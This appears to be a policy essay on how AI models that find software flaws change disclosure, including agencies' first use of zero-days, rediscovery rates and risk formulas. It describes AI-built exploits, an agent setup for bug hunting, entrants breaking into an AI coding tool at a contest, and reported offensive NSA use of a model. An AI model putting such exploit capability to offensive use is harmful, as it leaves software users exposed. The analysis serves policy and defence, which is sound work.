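In an early result, Athena confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run of Mythos, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of the flaws let an attacker run programs on a machine without logging in. This shows that a private group can find and check serious flaws quickly, though it would be more useful to know how soon the project fixed them and users installed the fixes.

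An industry program should be easier for foreign vendors to trust because no spy agency is a partner. The Linux Foundation also works closely with the people who write open-source code. But private programs have their own conflicts of interest. A company that sells fixes may serve its customers first, and a member that learns of a flaw early can protect its own products while others wait. Private groups also aren't necessarily better at keeping secrets. The PHP Foundation accuses Chainguard, which runs Athena, of breaking the embargo on the PHP flaws.

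When there are several programs, a developer that reports the same flaw to all of them greatly increases the number of people who know about it, while one that picks a single program may fail to warn people who need to know. Lorenc says that he and others who run industry programs hope to work with Gold Eagle and with each other. He expects some kind of flowchart for each flaw, showing whom to tell and in what order. Maintainers would be the natural people to decide that order, as they do under OpenAI's plan.

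### Legal risks for companies that report

A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems gives the government evidence that the systems were insecure. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that this could expose the bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, security chief at the software company Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may be especially reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet. He wants the law to protect companies that report flaws.

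AI developers have less to fear from reporting because most of their findings concern other people's software. But a developer that tests a vendor's private code with permission may have agreed by contract to keep the results confidential, and giving them to the government could breach that contract. Developers also need banks and vendors to take part, because a clearinghouse cannot tell which operators are exposed if they avoid it.

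The 2015 information-sharing law is meant to reduce these risks. For information that meets its conditions, it protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts what they submit from disclosure under public-records requests. It also covers sharing between companies, so members of the industry programs may benefit too.

The law is temporary, however. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in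 Senate stalemate*). At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A developer that plans to report a flaw to the clearinghouse in 2027 cannot yet count on the law's protection.

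## The case for giving intelligence agencies first use

A patch protects everyone who installs it, including terrorists and foreign spies. Defenders of government hacking therefore want intelligence agencies to be able to use some flaws before vendors repair them. They have mostly discussed flaws that agencies find or buy themselves. For an AI developer, first use would mean reporting a flaw to an agency and telling the vendor months or years later, or never.

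### What agencies do with zero-days

Rick Ledgett made the case in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017), after stepping down as deputy director of the NSA that spring. He wrote that American agencies use hacking tools every day to protect troops in war zones, identify threats to Americans abroad and disrupt terrorist plots. He argued that people would die if the agencies gave up those tools.

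Hacking can also replace more dangerous ways of getting the same information. Aitel and Tait (2016), in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, point out that tapping a line in a foreign country used to put human agents at risk. Tait had worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and for Google's Project Zero. The security researcher Michael Coppola gives an example in *Google: Stop Burning Counterterrorism Operations* (2024). In the late 2000s, an American special operations command sent soldiers and Iraqi recruits into internet cafés to infect computers that terrorists used. Coppola says the monitoring led to hundreds of captures, but kidnappers seized and killed some of the recruits. He says an agency that can infect such a computer remotely doesn't need to send anyone.

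Coppola's other examples come from the war against ISIS. In 2016 Australian hackers disabled the group's phones at chosen moments during a battle in Iraq, which pushed its fighters onto less secure channels. Weapons programmes are another target. Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, exploited several Windows zero-days and damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

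These are serious benefits, but the public accounts rarely show that an agency needed a zero-day to get them. Coppola does not identify the flaws behind the Australian and American operations. Aitel and Tait themselves say that most breaches in the United States happen without a zero-day, and an agency can often use a stolen password or an old flaw that the target never patched. Zero-days matter most against careful people who keep their devices up to date, and these probably include some of the most important targets.

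### Disarmament and mass patching

Ledgett and Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, both compared disclosing every flaw to "unilateral disarmament". In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do*, Joyce wrote that he knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found. He also rejected keeping every flaw secret. Ledgett added that allies might stop trusting the United States with their own secrets if it gave away the flaws it knew about. emptywheel's *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017) objected that Ledgett was treating his critics as absolutists.

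The comparison with disarmament fits an AI developer poorly. If Anthropic reports every flaw it finds, the NSA still has the flaws it already knew about and can look for more. But Anthropic may report some flaws that the NSA is already using, and the patches will close them.

*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green has taken this worry further. Governments turned to hacking partly because encryption kept them out of suspects' phones. If technology companies use AI to search and patch their products continuously, agencies and the commercial hacking firms that supply many of them could lose that access too.

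Such losses would take a long time to replace. Aitel and Tait estimated that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw, because it has to build a dependable tool and fit it into its operations. They also doubted that disclosure helped defenders much, since removing one flaw at a time hardly slows anyone looking for others. They accepted that the argument for disclosure would be stronger if the NSA gave vendors hundreds of flaws at once. AI developers now report flaws on that scale, so the same reasoning suggests that both the benefit to defenders and the loss to agencies have grown.

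A developer that finds a flaw by scanning code normally can't tell whether an agency is using it. In the narrowest version of first use, an agency could compare the developer's findings with its own list before the vendor is told, and ask for a delay where a flaw is part of a current operation. But each request would reveal to the developer's staff which flaw the agency cared about, unless the agency also asked for delays on flaws it wasn't using. Users would then wait longer for some patches just to hide the agency's interest in other flaws.

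### Using a flaw first and disclosing it later

One compromise is to give an agency a few months with each flaw and then tell the vendor, which Aitel and Tait called "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". A careful government may store records of its network traffic. When Microsoft publishes a patch, that government can search the records for signs that somebody used the flaw, and so find machines that the NSA has infected. It may also learn techniques to copy.

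This is a good argument against disclosing a flaw after an agency has used it, but it supports telling the vendor at once about a flaw that an AI developer has just found. If no agency has used the flaw yet, a patch exposes no past operation, and the agency loses only an opportunity. Once an agency has used the flaw, it has something to protect and a reason to ask for more time, so a temporary period of first use might be hard to end.

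The period of first use would also have to be long to be very useful. Two years is probably too high an estimate for 2026, because models can now write exploits quickly, but an agency still has to choose targets, test its tool and avoid detection. Thirty days might not be enough for that, while a one-year period would leave every other user exposed throughout.

Another old argument, made in The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*, is that if the government buys flaws and then discloses them, taxpayers subsidize the security of large software companies. This does not apply when an AI developer pays for the search, because the government has spent nothing on the flaw.

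### "Nobody but us"

In the past, a country could often attack a rival's communications equipment while protecting its own. Buchanan (2017), in *Nobody But Us*, describes how attack and defence stopped being separate as friendly and hostile countries came to use the same technology. Terrorists and ordinary citizens carry the same phones, and governments everywhere run the same operating systems, so a flaw that the NSA uses to break into a foreign ministry may also give foreign agencies access to American government systems.

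Buchanan explains that for several decades the American answer to this problem was "nobody but us", which the NSA shortens to NOBUS. Under this doctrine, an agency can safely keep a flaw secret if only its own side can exploit it, perhaps because an attack requires enormous computing power, a tap on a particular cable or very rare skill.

AI most weakens the part of the case that assumes the skill to build exploits is scarce. In 2016 Aitel and Tait wrote that almost all the ability to build reliable exploits lay within intelligence agencies and a few companies, and that money could not quickly produce more of it. Goldstein recounts in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that, ten years later, Anthropic engineers "with no formal security training" asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*,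 a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as a big improvement on predecessors that mostly failed against real targets.

Keeping source code secret may not hide a flaw for long either. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects that AI tools will soon find flaws by analysing a copy of the finished product. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May Google identified the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a zero-day and attack people with it. The flaw let the attacker get past two-factor authentication, the extra code that many websites require at login.

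Joyce offered a different reason to think that keeping flaws is safe. He argued that because the United States cannot see what its adversaries have found, its disclosures are unlikely to close the holes they use. That doesn't follow, because officials who don't know which flaws a rival has can't know that the two collections rarely overlap. Aitel and Tait more cautiously said that there was no clear evidence of overlap with Russian and Chinese zero-days. But they were writing about human researchers in 2016, each with their own methods, so their claim is weak evidence about similar models searching the same code.

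A weaker version of "nobody but us" may still hold, because a developer with an unreleased model can probably find some flaws that nobody else can find yet. But Goldstein notes that leading AI companies usually copy each other's capabilities within months, and The Next Web describes a large effort by Chinese laboratories to train cheaper models on Claude's answers. An agency relying on such a lead would have to guess when it will end, since its rivals won't announce that they have caught up. Weaknesses that an attacker can exploit only from a special position on a network should remain exclusive for longer, but a developer that looks for bugs by reading code will rarely find them.

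### Google and the counterterrorism operation

The clearest case of a company closing off a friendly government's access began in February 2020, when Google's Project Zero noticed a group of expert hackers using unknown flaws. The group returned in October. Stone (2021), a member of Project Zero, reports that about two dozen websites were sending visitors to two servers, which attacked Windows, iOS and Android devices through their browsers. The servers seemed to select victims by internet address and type of device.

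Google collected seven zero-days from the October attacks, which brought the hacking group's total to at least 11 in under a year. Google reported the flaws to the vendors, who patched them. In January and March 2021 it published detailed analyses of the exploits, without naming the hackers.

MIT Technology Review's *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021) revealed that the hackers whose operation Google had shut down worked for a Western government and had been hunting terrorists. Google's teams knew who the hackers were and whom they were targeting. The magazine could not establish whether Google had warned any officials before publishing its findings. The newsletter Security Conversations (2021) attributed the operation to a member of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Pixel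 Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* (2024) said that, to the writer's knowledge, neither the country nor the targets had been publicly identified.

The government lost the use of at least 11 flaws and, by these accounts, a live operation. Nobody has shown publicly that an attack succeeded or that anyone died because of this, though such evidence would probably be secret. A former senior US intelligence official told MIT Technology Review that some allies cannot rebuild an operation quickly, but Stone's account suggests that this group had considerable reserves of exploits. It had already returned once with a new set, and when Google patched the first Chrome flaw it used in October, it switched to another.

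Some Google staff disagreed with others about the decision, with some thinking the company should never expose counterterrorism work and others that it was entitled to protect its users. The company reasoned that somebody else would eventually use the same flaws, whoever was using them now. The former official replied that hacking under democratic oversight deserves different treatment from hacking by an authoritarian state. But Michael Daniel, the former White House adviser, told the magazine that many Western allies have much less oversight than the United States. A company that made exceptions for democracies would have to judge how well each one supervises its spies.

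The argument continued for years. Coppola called Google's decision "a grave, potentially deadly misstep" and said interests other than product security need to be represented. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, answered that general-purpose software does not exist to serve government operations and that everyone deserves good security. Pixel Envy argued that Google was right to have the flaws fixed but that the choice was politically and ethically fraught.

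Google decided both to report the flaws and to publish its analysis of the attacks, and the case for reporting is stronger. The patches protected everyone who used those browsers and phones. The analysis taught defenders how such attacks work, but it also exposed a friendly agency's methods. Some security companies remove friendly governments' malware without publishing anything about it, and Google could have published its analysis later without delaying the patches. An AI developer that finds a flaw in source code will usually have to decide only whether to report it, because it has not caught anyone using the flaw.

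### An agency with its own copy of the model

An intelligence agency that can use a developer's model doesn't need the developer's list of flaws. Section 3 of the executive order that created Gold Eagle gives such an agency a way to get a model early. Under the Federal Register text, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough in cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

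An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to The Next Web. The White House shortened the period because it worried about losing ground to China. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as press accounts often say, and those partners may have the model long before the public does. Given how much Project Glasswing's partners found in their first month, an agency that searched during its 30 days could know of many flaws before any vendor had a chance to look for them.

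The order doesn't state whether, during this period, the NSA may search for flaws to exploit or may only test what the model can do. A developer could settle this in its agreement with the government, for example by allowing tests on systems built for testing but not searches for flaws in real products.

The NSA apparently had Mythos Preview before the order existed. Axios reported in April 2026 that the agency was using the model, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*. In June the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using the model "for offensive cyber operations" (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The stated reason was that America's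 adversaries would surely use AI in the same way. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

Many outlets repeated the June story, but they relied on one newspaper's unnamed sources. According to TechSpot, the engineers reportedly guided NSA staff and adapted the model to particular uses. It remained unclear whether they helped with live operations, or whether the agency had used the model in any. One source said the model would be useful for entering foreign networks, and Daily Security Review names China and Iran as possible targets. The evidence that the NSA has the model is therefore better than the evidence of how it has used it.

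If the reports are right, they weaken the case for asking developers to hand over their findings. Anthropic's scans concentrate on open-source software that people use worldwide, including in American hospitals and banks. Aitel and Tait treat a flaw as too dangerous to keep if Americans use the software widely and adversaries rarely do. An agency would prefer flaws in software that adversaries use and Americans rarely do, such as a messaging app used only by a foreign army, and it can look for those with its own model.

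Cost would not be much of an obstacle. OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel came to roughly $1.2 million in all.

But having the model does not give an agency everything that first use would. If Anthropic scans the same program with the same model, it may find the same flaw and report it to the vendor. Exploits that the NSA builds with its copy would then not last long in popular software. The agency might ask the AI developer not to scan certain products, and that request would be even harder for outsiders to detect than a delayed report.

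### Whether plentiful flaws are easier to give up

When software flaws are plentiful, an agency loses less by disclosing one, because it gives up only the intelligence it would miss while finding another way in and the resources it spends on the search.

The same abundance could make an agency keep more. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that at least one of its flaws in a certain product will still work in a year. If vendors repair each flaw with probability *p* in any month, and the repairs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* flaws survives is:

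1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)¹²)ⁿ

If each flaw has a 2% chance of being repaired each month, an agency needs only two to be confident that at least one will stay usable. If AI raises that chance to 10%, it needs about nine. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how faster patching can give a cautious agency a reason to build a larger stockpile. Aitel and Tait wanted a deep reserve for similar reasons. An agency may lose its tools suddenly in a leak, and it sometimes uses an entirely new set against a single target to avoid being recognized.

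Whether an agency needs the reserve depends on how quickly it can replace a flaw. If it can find and test a new one in two days, it can wait until it needs one, and keeping nine is an unnecessary risk. If the work still takes months, it will want to keep all nine. Attacks on phones are likely to remain slow to develop, because they usually need several flaws that work together. The iPhone attack in the Google case used one flaw in Safari's font handling and two in the operating system.

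If Green is right, agencies will become less willing to disclose flaws once vendors have removed most of those that models can find, because the rest will be scarce and valuable. There is little sign of scarcity yet, even in PHP, whose maintainers were still patching critical flaws a month after the emergency repair. For the next few years, agencies can probably disclose more than they did when Ledgett was at the NSA without running short. They may choose not to, because a large supply of flaws also lets them run more operations.

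### Whether the developer joins the attack

Microsoft, Apple and Google are Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, and their phones, browsers and operating systems are the ones spies most want to break into. The Next Web reports that the wider group includes Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. If Anthropic found a flaw in Samsung's software and gave it to the NSA first, it would be helping a government break into a partner's products. The operation that Google stopped had attacked people through Samsung's browser.

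Defenders of the arrangement at the NSA say it is not new. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that contractors with security clearances have always worked beside government hackers, and that the tool has changed but the operating model has not. A country that thinks its hacking operations are legitimate needs people to build the tools, and an engineer who helps with a lawful operation against a weapons programme has not obviously done anything wrong.

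This argument answers the complaint that an AI company should never work with spies, but it is less convincing as a case for handing over flaws. A traditional contractor sells exploits to the government without claiming to protect the software's makers. Anthropic asks maintainers to trust its reports, and it tests some vendors' private code with their permission. If it passed a flaw from that work to an agency and kept the vendor waiting, it would be using access the vendor gave it for defence to help the agency instead.

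Coppola would reply that a company cannot stay out of national security, because reporting a flaw can also end an intelligence operation. That is true, but a developer that reports every flaw treats all governments alike and makes its customers safer. Giving an agency first use favors one government and leaves customers exposed, usually without their knowledge. If a developer does this for the US government, officials in other countries where it has customers will have grounds to ask for the same.

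Selling a model to an agency falls between these cases. The developer supplies a general tool, and the agency decides what to look for. The agency must follow its own laws, and the VEP applies to what it finds. The developer's responsibility increases as its staff adapt the model to particular targets.

Having engineers inside the NSA creates a further difficulty for Anthropic, which also promises to report flaws. If the engineers see a zero-day that the agency has found with Claude, secrecy rules would normally stop them from telling the vendor, or even their own colleagues. This would not break Anthropic's disclosure policy, which covers only flaws that the company finds itself, but a vendor reading the policy would have no way to know that some employees knew of a flaw the company could not report. Anthropic could say publicly whether its engineers have access to the agency's findings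 without revealing any of those findings.

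## How soon someone else finds the same flaw

If an agency keeps a flaw in a popular phone secret and nobody else finds it for ten years, the phone's owners lose very little. If a hostile agency finds it next month, all the owners are open to attack, including the first agency's own officials. An AI developer that waits six months to report a flaw takes the same risk with other people's security. Much of the disagreement about withholding flaws is about how often someone else finds the same flaw. Trey Herr, then a researcher at Harvard, told CyberScoop in 2017 that if the rediscovery rate was as high as the Harvard data suggested, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each one more strictly.

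### Two measurements from 2017

Researchers can rarely study a secret collection of flaws, but the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got access to one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) describes 207 exploits that a private research group, which RAND called BUSBY, gathered between 2002 and 2016. RAND treated the collection as a stand-in for a government's.

RAND divided the 14 years into one-year intervals and calculated the share of BUSBY's secret flaws that outsiders had found and published by the end of each. It then removed those flaws and added BUSBY's new finds before starting the next interval. The median share was 5.7% with one-year intervals and 0.87% with 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%. RAND also estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, using a method from medical research that accounts for flaws still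 secret when the study ended. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

The two headline figures, 5.7% and 6.9 years, do not fit together well. If outsiders found a steady 5.7% of flaws each year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years, not 6.9. And if a quarter of flaws become public within 18 months, about 17% should become public in the first year. The method explains part of the gap. The 5.7% is a median, so it does not show how high the rate was in the worst years, and each count includes flaws that BUSBY had acquired only weeks earlier, when outsiders had had little time to find them. Some flaws may also have become public because of something BUSBY did. So 5.7% probably understates the chance that a particular flaw becomes public in its first year, though some of those cases would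 not be rediscoveries.

Some people in the trade also thought RAND's estimate of average life was too high. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software makers' records to count how many serious flaws at least two different parties had reported. When two people report the same Firefox bug before Mozilla has fixed it, for example, Mozilla's staff mark one report as a duplicate. Of the 2,679 flaws in the sample, 340 (12.7%) had a duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and OpenSSL's records are incomplete, crediting only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed.

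These figures correct the first version of the study, which in July 2017 gave 15 to 20% for Android and the two browsers. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* contrasted that range with RAND's 6%. Later that month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also withdrew an estimate of how many of the NSA's flaws other people find each year, because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the agency holds.

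Even after the correction, the two studies' results differ widely, especially over the first three months, which matter most to a developer thinking of delaying a report.

| Flaws studied | Found by others within 3 months | Found by others within a year |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's private collection | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Both studies could be roughly right, because RAND measured how often flaws in a secret collection became public, while the Harvard team measured how often two people reported the same flaw to its maker. Many people search Chrome and Android, often for rewards, so they are likely to find the same bugs. BUSBY's flaws were in the products of 64 vendors, some of which probably attracted few other searchers. Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for software companies, told Herr and colleagues that people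 rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level less severe.

The Harvard method also miscounts independent finders in both directions. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count leaves out later finders. But some of the finders it counts were not truly independent, because a well-known researcher who publishes several flaws in one program encourages others to look there.

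Neither study measured how often an adversary finds the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who also work in secret. RAND could count only flaws that became public, and a foreign agency that found a flaw and used it secretly would not appear in either study's data. The only direct evidence about the NSA is a very small sample. Others had already found one of the five serious flaws in a leaked set of its tools.

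### Duplicate reports in 2026

The Linux kernel security team used to get two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the reports, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that every day the team now saw the same bug reported by two different people, which he described as "something that never happened before".

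Other developers saw the same change. Clemens Lang of the Linux company Red Hat said that several groups using AI had reported the same flaws while the flaws were still secret. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that this was happening on the kernel within the few days it took to merge a fix. In *Documentation*, an email to other kernel developers in May, Tarreau (2026) mentioned up to three reports of one problem within two days.

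This is good evidence of independent rediscovery because the reports go to a private list, so the second finder would not normally have seen the first report. Many of the finders probably used the same models on the same code, but an attacker could do that too. Herr and colleagues also counted two people as independent finders if they found the same flaw with the same tool.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret, and proposed reporting such bugs in public. Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true", because luck and the user's skill still matter, and wanted an exception for the rare bug that nobody else is likely to have found. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI's help to treat it as public, but they should not publish code that triggers it.

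Torvalds excluded work that needs special hardware or the resources of a state, so the argument does not fully cover a flaw that Anthropic finds with a model it has not released. Others may not be able to find that flaw until they have an equally good model. The rule is also easier to accept for Linux, whose maintainers can often fix a bug within days, than for a project that needs two months to fix one.

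The kernel developers have not published a rediscovery rate. Tarreau said how many people reported the bugs that came in most often, but not what share of bugs had only one finder. People were already publicly discussing about a third of the flaws in OpenAI's kernel scan, which is the closest available figure to a rate. That share is higher than any figure in the table, but it covers one heavily searched program, and the model may have been able to read some of the discussions. Anthropic has said only that rediscovery is rising. It could answer much of the question by publishing how many of its more than 5,000 reports described flaws that someone else had also reported.

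Outside Linux, the PHP flaw had at least two independent finders. In May, two entrants at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin broke into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using flaws the organizers already knew about, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). But rediscovery is not yet universal. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organizers still paid for 47 different zero-days.

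Some apparent rediscoveries are really leaks, since a person who works out a flaw from a public code change can look like a second finder. Developers have also worried that a model might learn about a secret flaw from one user and reveal it to another. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman answered that Linux embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model. His argument is weaker for a flaw that somebody keeps secret for a year.

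### Searches that knew where to look

In November 1998, Niels Provos added code to OpenBSD with a flaw that Mythos Preview found 27 years later. Soon after Anthropic announced the discovery, Provos reported in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* that he had found the same flaw with cheaper models that anyone could buy.

Provos had built a system in which one AI agent decides what to investigate and sends other agents to do it, while a shared journal records what they learn. When Provos gave it the old OpenBSD code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code but did not prove that it could crash a machine. Provos then guided Claude Opus 4.6 by hand until it found the exact input needed, one narrow case among 4.3 billion possible values, and crashed a test machine. In a later post, Provos reported reproducing the result with other models, including GLM 5.1, a Chinese model whose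 weights anyone can download.

Provos pointed the system at code that he knew contained a flaw. The result was therefore not independent rediscovery, although Uren (2026) called it that in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*. OpenBSD has millions of lines of code, and choosing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw. The test does show that a hint can be enough. If an attacker learns which part of a program contains a secret flaw, a fairly ordinary model may be able to find it.

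Provos's other results are more worrying for anyone who wants to keep flaws secret. Without a known flaw to aim for, the same system found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. GLM 5.1 found a flaw that had been in a popular library for 18 years, although Provos needed a stronger model and some manual work to establish how serious it was. A search cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Nobody else is known to have found the same flaws, so these are not rediscoveries, but they show that a rival does not need Anthropic's best model to find old and serious flaws.

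In 2026 the security company Forescout gave eight models a version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, and asked each model five times to find a flaw that would let an attacker take control. Forescout knew this version contained such flaws and had removed some of the easier ones. Three models found a flaw that Forescout had published in 2023. They may have reproduced it from their training data, because all three described it as the public record did, and that record differed from Forescout's own analysis.

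One model, Opus 4.6, also found a flaw that nobody had reported, but only in one of its five attempts. The other seven models missed it in all 35 of theirs. Judging by this small sample, a rival using a different model, or even the same one, would probably not find a new flaw on the first try. But attempts are cheap enough to repeat. If Opus really has a one-in-five chance each time, ten more attempts would find the flaw about 89% of the time and cost perhaps $1,500 at Provos's prices.

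### What happens to 1,000 kept flaws

Suppose an agency or a developer keeps 1,000 flaws and nobody fixes them. If other people find a share *q* of the remaining flaws each month, the number they will have found after a year is:

1,000 × (1 − (1 − *q*)¹²)

If others find 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they find 100 of 1,000 in the first month and 90 in the second. The table compares this rate with RAND's yearly rate and with 20% a year, which is close to the rate for Android.

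| Rate of rediscovery | Found after 1 month | Found after 3 months | Found after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 5 | 15 | 57 |
| 20% a year | 18 | 54 | 200 |
| 10% a month | 100 | 271 | 718 |

Nobody has measured a rediscovery rate of 10% a month, but the rate could get that high if similar models keep searching the same programs. A developer that withheld 1,000 flaws for three months at that rate would expose users to more rediscoveries than one that withheld them for a year at the Android rate.

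The calculation spreads rediscoveries evenly over time, which is probably wrong. In the Android data, 64% of a year's rediscoveries happened within the first month. If 1,000 flaws followed that pattern, with 20% rediscovered in a year, others would find nearly 130 of them in the first month instead of 18. One likely reason rediscoveries cluster early is that several people start searching at the same time, for example after someone publishes a new technique.

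New models could have the same effect on a larger scale. Uren expects a wave of discoveries each time a company releases a stronger model, because many people will immediately run it on common software. A flaw that a developer found with an unreleased model might therefore stay secret for months, and then several other people might find it within a week. The developer may know when it will release its own model, but not when other companies will release theirs, so it has good reason to report such flaws early, even if nobody else seems to be finding them yet.

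### Weighing intelligence against harm

An agency can turn the rate of rediscovery into a simple rule. It should keep a flaw only if:

*V* > *p* × *H*

*V* is the value of the intelligence a government expects to gain while it keeps the flaw secret. *H* is the harm a hostile party would do with the flaw, and *p* is the chance that such a party finds and uses it during that time. *p* is lower than the rate of rediscovery because many of the people who rediscover a flaw are friendly and report it.

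Suppose a flaw would give an agency intelligence worth $2 million over a year, an attack using it would cost $100 million, and one in four people who rediscover such a flaw would attack with it. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, the chance of an attack is about 1.4%, so the expected harm is $1.4 million and the agency should keep the flaw. At 20% a year the expected harm is $5 million, and at 10% a month it is about $18 million, so the agency should disclose it. The decision changes when rediscovery reaches 8% a year, so the gap between the RAND and Harvard figures is enough to reverse it, even before any effect of AI.

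The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Disclosure would prevent the harm.** Patches do not reach everyone, so *H* should include only the harm that disclosure would avoid.
- **The intelligence is worth the same however fast others find the flaw.** In practice, a friendly finder will report it and the agency will lose its access, so *V* falls as rediscovery rises. This strengthens the case for disclosure.
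- **The agency can compare intelligence with harm and counts everyone affected.** If it leaves out people in other countries, it will keep too many flaws.
- **Each flaw is a separate risk.** One new model could reveal hundreds of kept flaws in the same week. Defenders might cope with any one of them but not with all of them at once.
- **Nobody steals the flaw.** Theft is not rediscovery, but it would add to *p*.

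Some people reject the comparison altogether. Ablon's list of arguments for disclosure includes the view that any chance of rediscovery, however small, may be too risky. Taken literally, this would rule out keeping any flaw secret, including one in a program that only a foreign army uses. The view makes more sense for software that runs hospitals or power stations, where *H* could be so large that nobody would rely on an estimate of *p*.

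For an AI developer that acts alone, *V* is zero because it has no spies who could use the flaw. The rule then favours reporting whenever there is any chance of hostile use. A developer can still use the rule to judge a delay by replacing *V* with the benefit of waiting. At RAND's rate, a week spent removing false reports adds little risk for users. At 10% a month, someone else would find about 25 of every 1,000 flaws during that week, before the maintainers had heard of them.

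### Whether patching can use up the supply

In 2014 the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. If a program has 50 serious flaws, fixing one removes 2% of what an attacker could find, and steady patching eventually leaves very few. If it has 50,000, fixing a hundred makes almost no difference. An agency that keeps a flaw in the second program secret does little harm, because an attacker can find another.

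Rediscovery rates can help to answer Geer's question, as Herr and colleagues suggested. Biologists use a similar idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If two teams search the same program independently, the total number of flaws is roughly:

(flaws team A found × flaws team B found) ÷ flaws both teams found

If two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program and 50 of them are the same, the estimated total is about 200. If only 5 are the same, the estimate is about 2,000. The true total is usually higher, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

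Evidence from before AI supported both answers. Ablon thought the long lives and low rediscovery rates in RAND's data might mean flaws are dense, or just that they are hard to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws was worth the effort, and cited earlier work showing that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone. Andy Ozment, who disagreed with Rescorla, found that Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one party for just under 8% of the flaws.

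AI has found so many flaws in well-tested programs that there were clearly far more than most people could see. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found far more flaws there, so the first search must have left many behind. PHP's second round of critical patches also suggests that the supply of flaws was large.

The flaws that ordinary tools can find may be running out faster. According to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*, Torvalds complained that people on the kernel's security list spent their time telling people who reported bugs that those bugs had been fixed a week or a month earlier. Many people using similar models to search a limited set of easy flaws would produce duplicate reports like these. That would also explain how rediscovery can be common while stronger models keep finding many new flaws.

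A better test would be to run the same model on a program repeatedly, fix what it finds each time, and see whether the count falls towards zero, then repeat the test with each new model. Uren wants the government to track whether each release finds more or fewer zero-days than the last. Nobody seems to have published a series of results like that yet.

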